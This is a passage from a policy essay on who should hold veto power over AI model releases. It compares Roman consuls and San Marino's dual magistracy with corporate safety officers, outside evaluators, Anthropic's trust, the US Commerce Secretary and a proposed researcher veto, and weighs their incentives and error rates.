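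A go-between can undermine dual approval. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that a second official reduced corruption by making bribers less certain of success, but that this benefit disappeared when an intermediary knew the lowest bribe an official would take. A consultant who works for both a developer and its reviewers could play a similar role.

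AI keyholders need to be able to talk to each other, in case one of them has misunderstood technical evidence, but each could first record a decision and the reasons for it. Schikora's officials also made their first choices separately, but no outsider saw those choices, so the officials could change them without embarrassment. A later reviewer could compare the keyholders' first decisions with their final ones and ask anyone who had changed their mind why. Changing the pairs would also help, since Schikora's officials kept the same partner for all ten rounds and had time to learn what worked. San Marino changes its pair every six months.

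### Who appoints the AI keyholders?

Nobody has to bribe an AI keyholder whose own shares rise in value when a model is released. An officer who holds $20 million of shares loses $1 million if a delay cuts the share price by 5%. The table sets a consul beside the kinds of keyholder that AI companies and governments use:

| Keyholder | Who chooses them | Who can remove them | Financial interest | Term | Who can take them to court |
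|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman consul | Voters | Nobody, in a normal year | Plunder, and often a province afterwards | One year | A citizen, after the term |
| Chief executive | Directors | Directors | Usually shares | Open-ended | Shareholders and prosecutors |
| Company safety officer | Chief executive or directors | The same people | Usually shares | Open-ended | Mainly the company |
| Anthropic trustee | Other trustees | Other trustees, by not re-electing them | No shares in Anthropic | One year | Anthropic and some shareholders |
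| US Commerce Secretary | President, with the Senate's consent | President | Conflict-of-interest rules apply | As long as the president wishes | Companies can challenge decisions; prosecutors can bring charges |
| Outside evaluator | Usually the developer | The developer, by not rehiring them | Fees | Length of the contract | Mainly the client |

The safety officer is the least like a consul, because the person the officer may need to refuse can often end the officer's career. An outside evaluator looks more independent but may depend just as much on the developer. A refusal that raises the chance of losing a $2 million contract by 30 percentage points would cost the evaluator $600,000 on average. The Trust's power to approve Anthropic's reviewers reduces this pressure a little, but the evaluator still wants to be hired again.

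The trustees most resemble the consuls in their one-year terms. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve for a year at a time and elect their own successors. The company and some long-standing shareholders could enforce the terms of the Trust, it said, but a member of the public harmed by a model could not. The trustees are chosen more like Roman priests than magistrates. Webb quotes a speech that Livy set in 300 BC, in which a politician treats fellow priests much like fellow consuls, but priests such as the augurs traditionally chose their own new colleagues, until a law in 104 BC gave voters the final choice. A group that selects its own successors is hard for an outsider to capture, but it can repeat the same mistakes for years.

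The Commerce Secretary can force a developer to obey, and voters can punish a bad decision by voting against the president's party. But the president can dismiss the secretary immediately for an unwelcome approval or refusal. A more independent government keyholder would need a fixed term and protection from dismissal except for misconduct. It would also need a court that could hear a developer's complaint soon enough for the ruling to make a difference.

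Penalties have to cover both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. If a reviewer loses 50 units for approving a model that does serious harm but nothing for refusing a safe one, the reviewer's safest course is to refuse everything. If the reviewer also loses 2 units for a wrongful refusal, they will approve a model when the chance of harm is below 2/52, or about 4%. Wrongful refusals are harder to prove, because nobody sees what the blocked model would have done. San Marino's review of omissions suggests a more practical rule: penalise a keyholder who never answered or never read the evidence, since both are easy to establish afterwards.

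### Experts or elected rivals?

A defender of appointed keyholders could reply that voters are poor judges of technical risk. The Roman electorate chose Varro and Flaminius, and it also chose Bibulus, who refused the land bill without finding a fault in it. An elected AI reviewer might block a harmless model because it was unpopular, or approve a dangerous one because voters expected it to create jobs. An appointed expert could interpret the test results and would not need to look tough before an election.

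Expert keyholders can do better than elected rivals even if the experts share many of their mistakes. Suppose two experts each misjudge 5% of proposals, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, while two elected rivals each misjudge 20%, independently. The experts would let through 2.6% of bad proposals and block 7.4% of good ones, while the rivals would let through 4% and block 36%.

If the experts' employer can pressure both of them into approving one bad proposal in ten, they let through about 12% of bad proposals, three times as many as the elected rivals. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how modest pressure can cancel a large advantage in skill. Appointed experts are the better choice if their independence is secure.

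Relying on experts did not solve this problem for Rome. The augurs held office for life and were the authorities on religious procedure, yet the candidates of 54 BC thought they could find three who would lie, though they may have been boasting. Even so, a secure job protects a keyholder only from dismissal, and an expert may still hope for money, favours or a better post later.

Elected politicians could appoint expert AI reviewers and leave the decisions to them. Appointment could require a two-thirds majority, as when San Marino's parliament appoints its constitutional judges, so that the governing party could not fill every place alone. Reviewers would serve one long term and could not own shares in an AI company. For some years afterwards, they could not work for a developer they had judged. This employment ban would discourage some good candidates, since most people with the right knowledge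 work in the industry, and reviewers would need high pay to compensate. The arrangement still seems better than electing reviewers directly, because voters would have an indirect say in who holds the key without having to judge a training run.

### A veto for researchers

Researchers inside a company or university know more about a model than most outside reviewers, and they usually know it earlier. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving researchers and affected communities a legally protected veto over some transfers and deployments of a system, but not over research or publication. The grounds would include a credible risk of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or breaches of international law. A committee would decide, the other side could appeal, and retaliation against objectors would be banned.

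The proposal addresses two weaknesses of the company officers in the table: the objectors would hear of a decision before it took effect, and their employer could not lawfully dismiss them for refusing. Making the decision collective also prevents one researcher's mistake from blocking a release. If each of 100 researchers could block a release alone, and each had a 1% chance of objecting wrongly, 63% of harmless releases would be blocked.

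Sahoo and colleagues support their case with a simple mathematical model in which responsibility weakens as more people handle a decision. With six people in the chain, only 13% of the responsibility remains enforceable. Adding a veto raises the figure to 100%, but only because the model assumes that a veto always works, and Bibulus's veto did not. The paper also presents international nuclear inspectors as an example of veto power, but inspectors who report a violation depend on governments to stop it.

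It is also unclear whom the researchers would answer to. Their colleagues might elect them, but those colleagues may own shares in the company or share a political view that most of the public does not. Protection from retaliation makes the researchers more independent but also harder to remove if they use the veto badly. Under the proposal, representatives of affected communities would sit beside technical experts and have equal power. That would bring in people whom no company pays, but someone would have to decide which communities counted and who could speak for them. If each representative answered only to one group, the committee could face the same difficulty as the government of Cyprus.

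A narrower power would avoid some of this. A committee of researchers could stop a deployment for 14 days by giving written reasons, and an independent panel would then have to decide whether the stop should continue. The researchers would not need a public mandate for such a short delay, and the panel would hear about the danger from people who had worked on the model. The researchers' protection against retaliation would have to cover promotions, pay and access to computers as well as dismissal, because a company can punish objectors without firing them.
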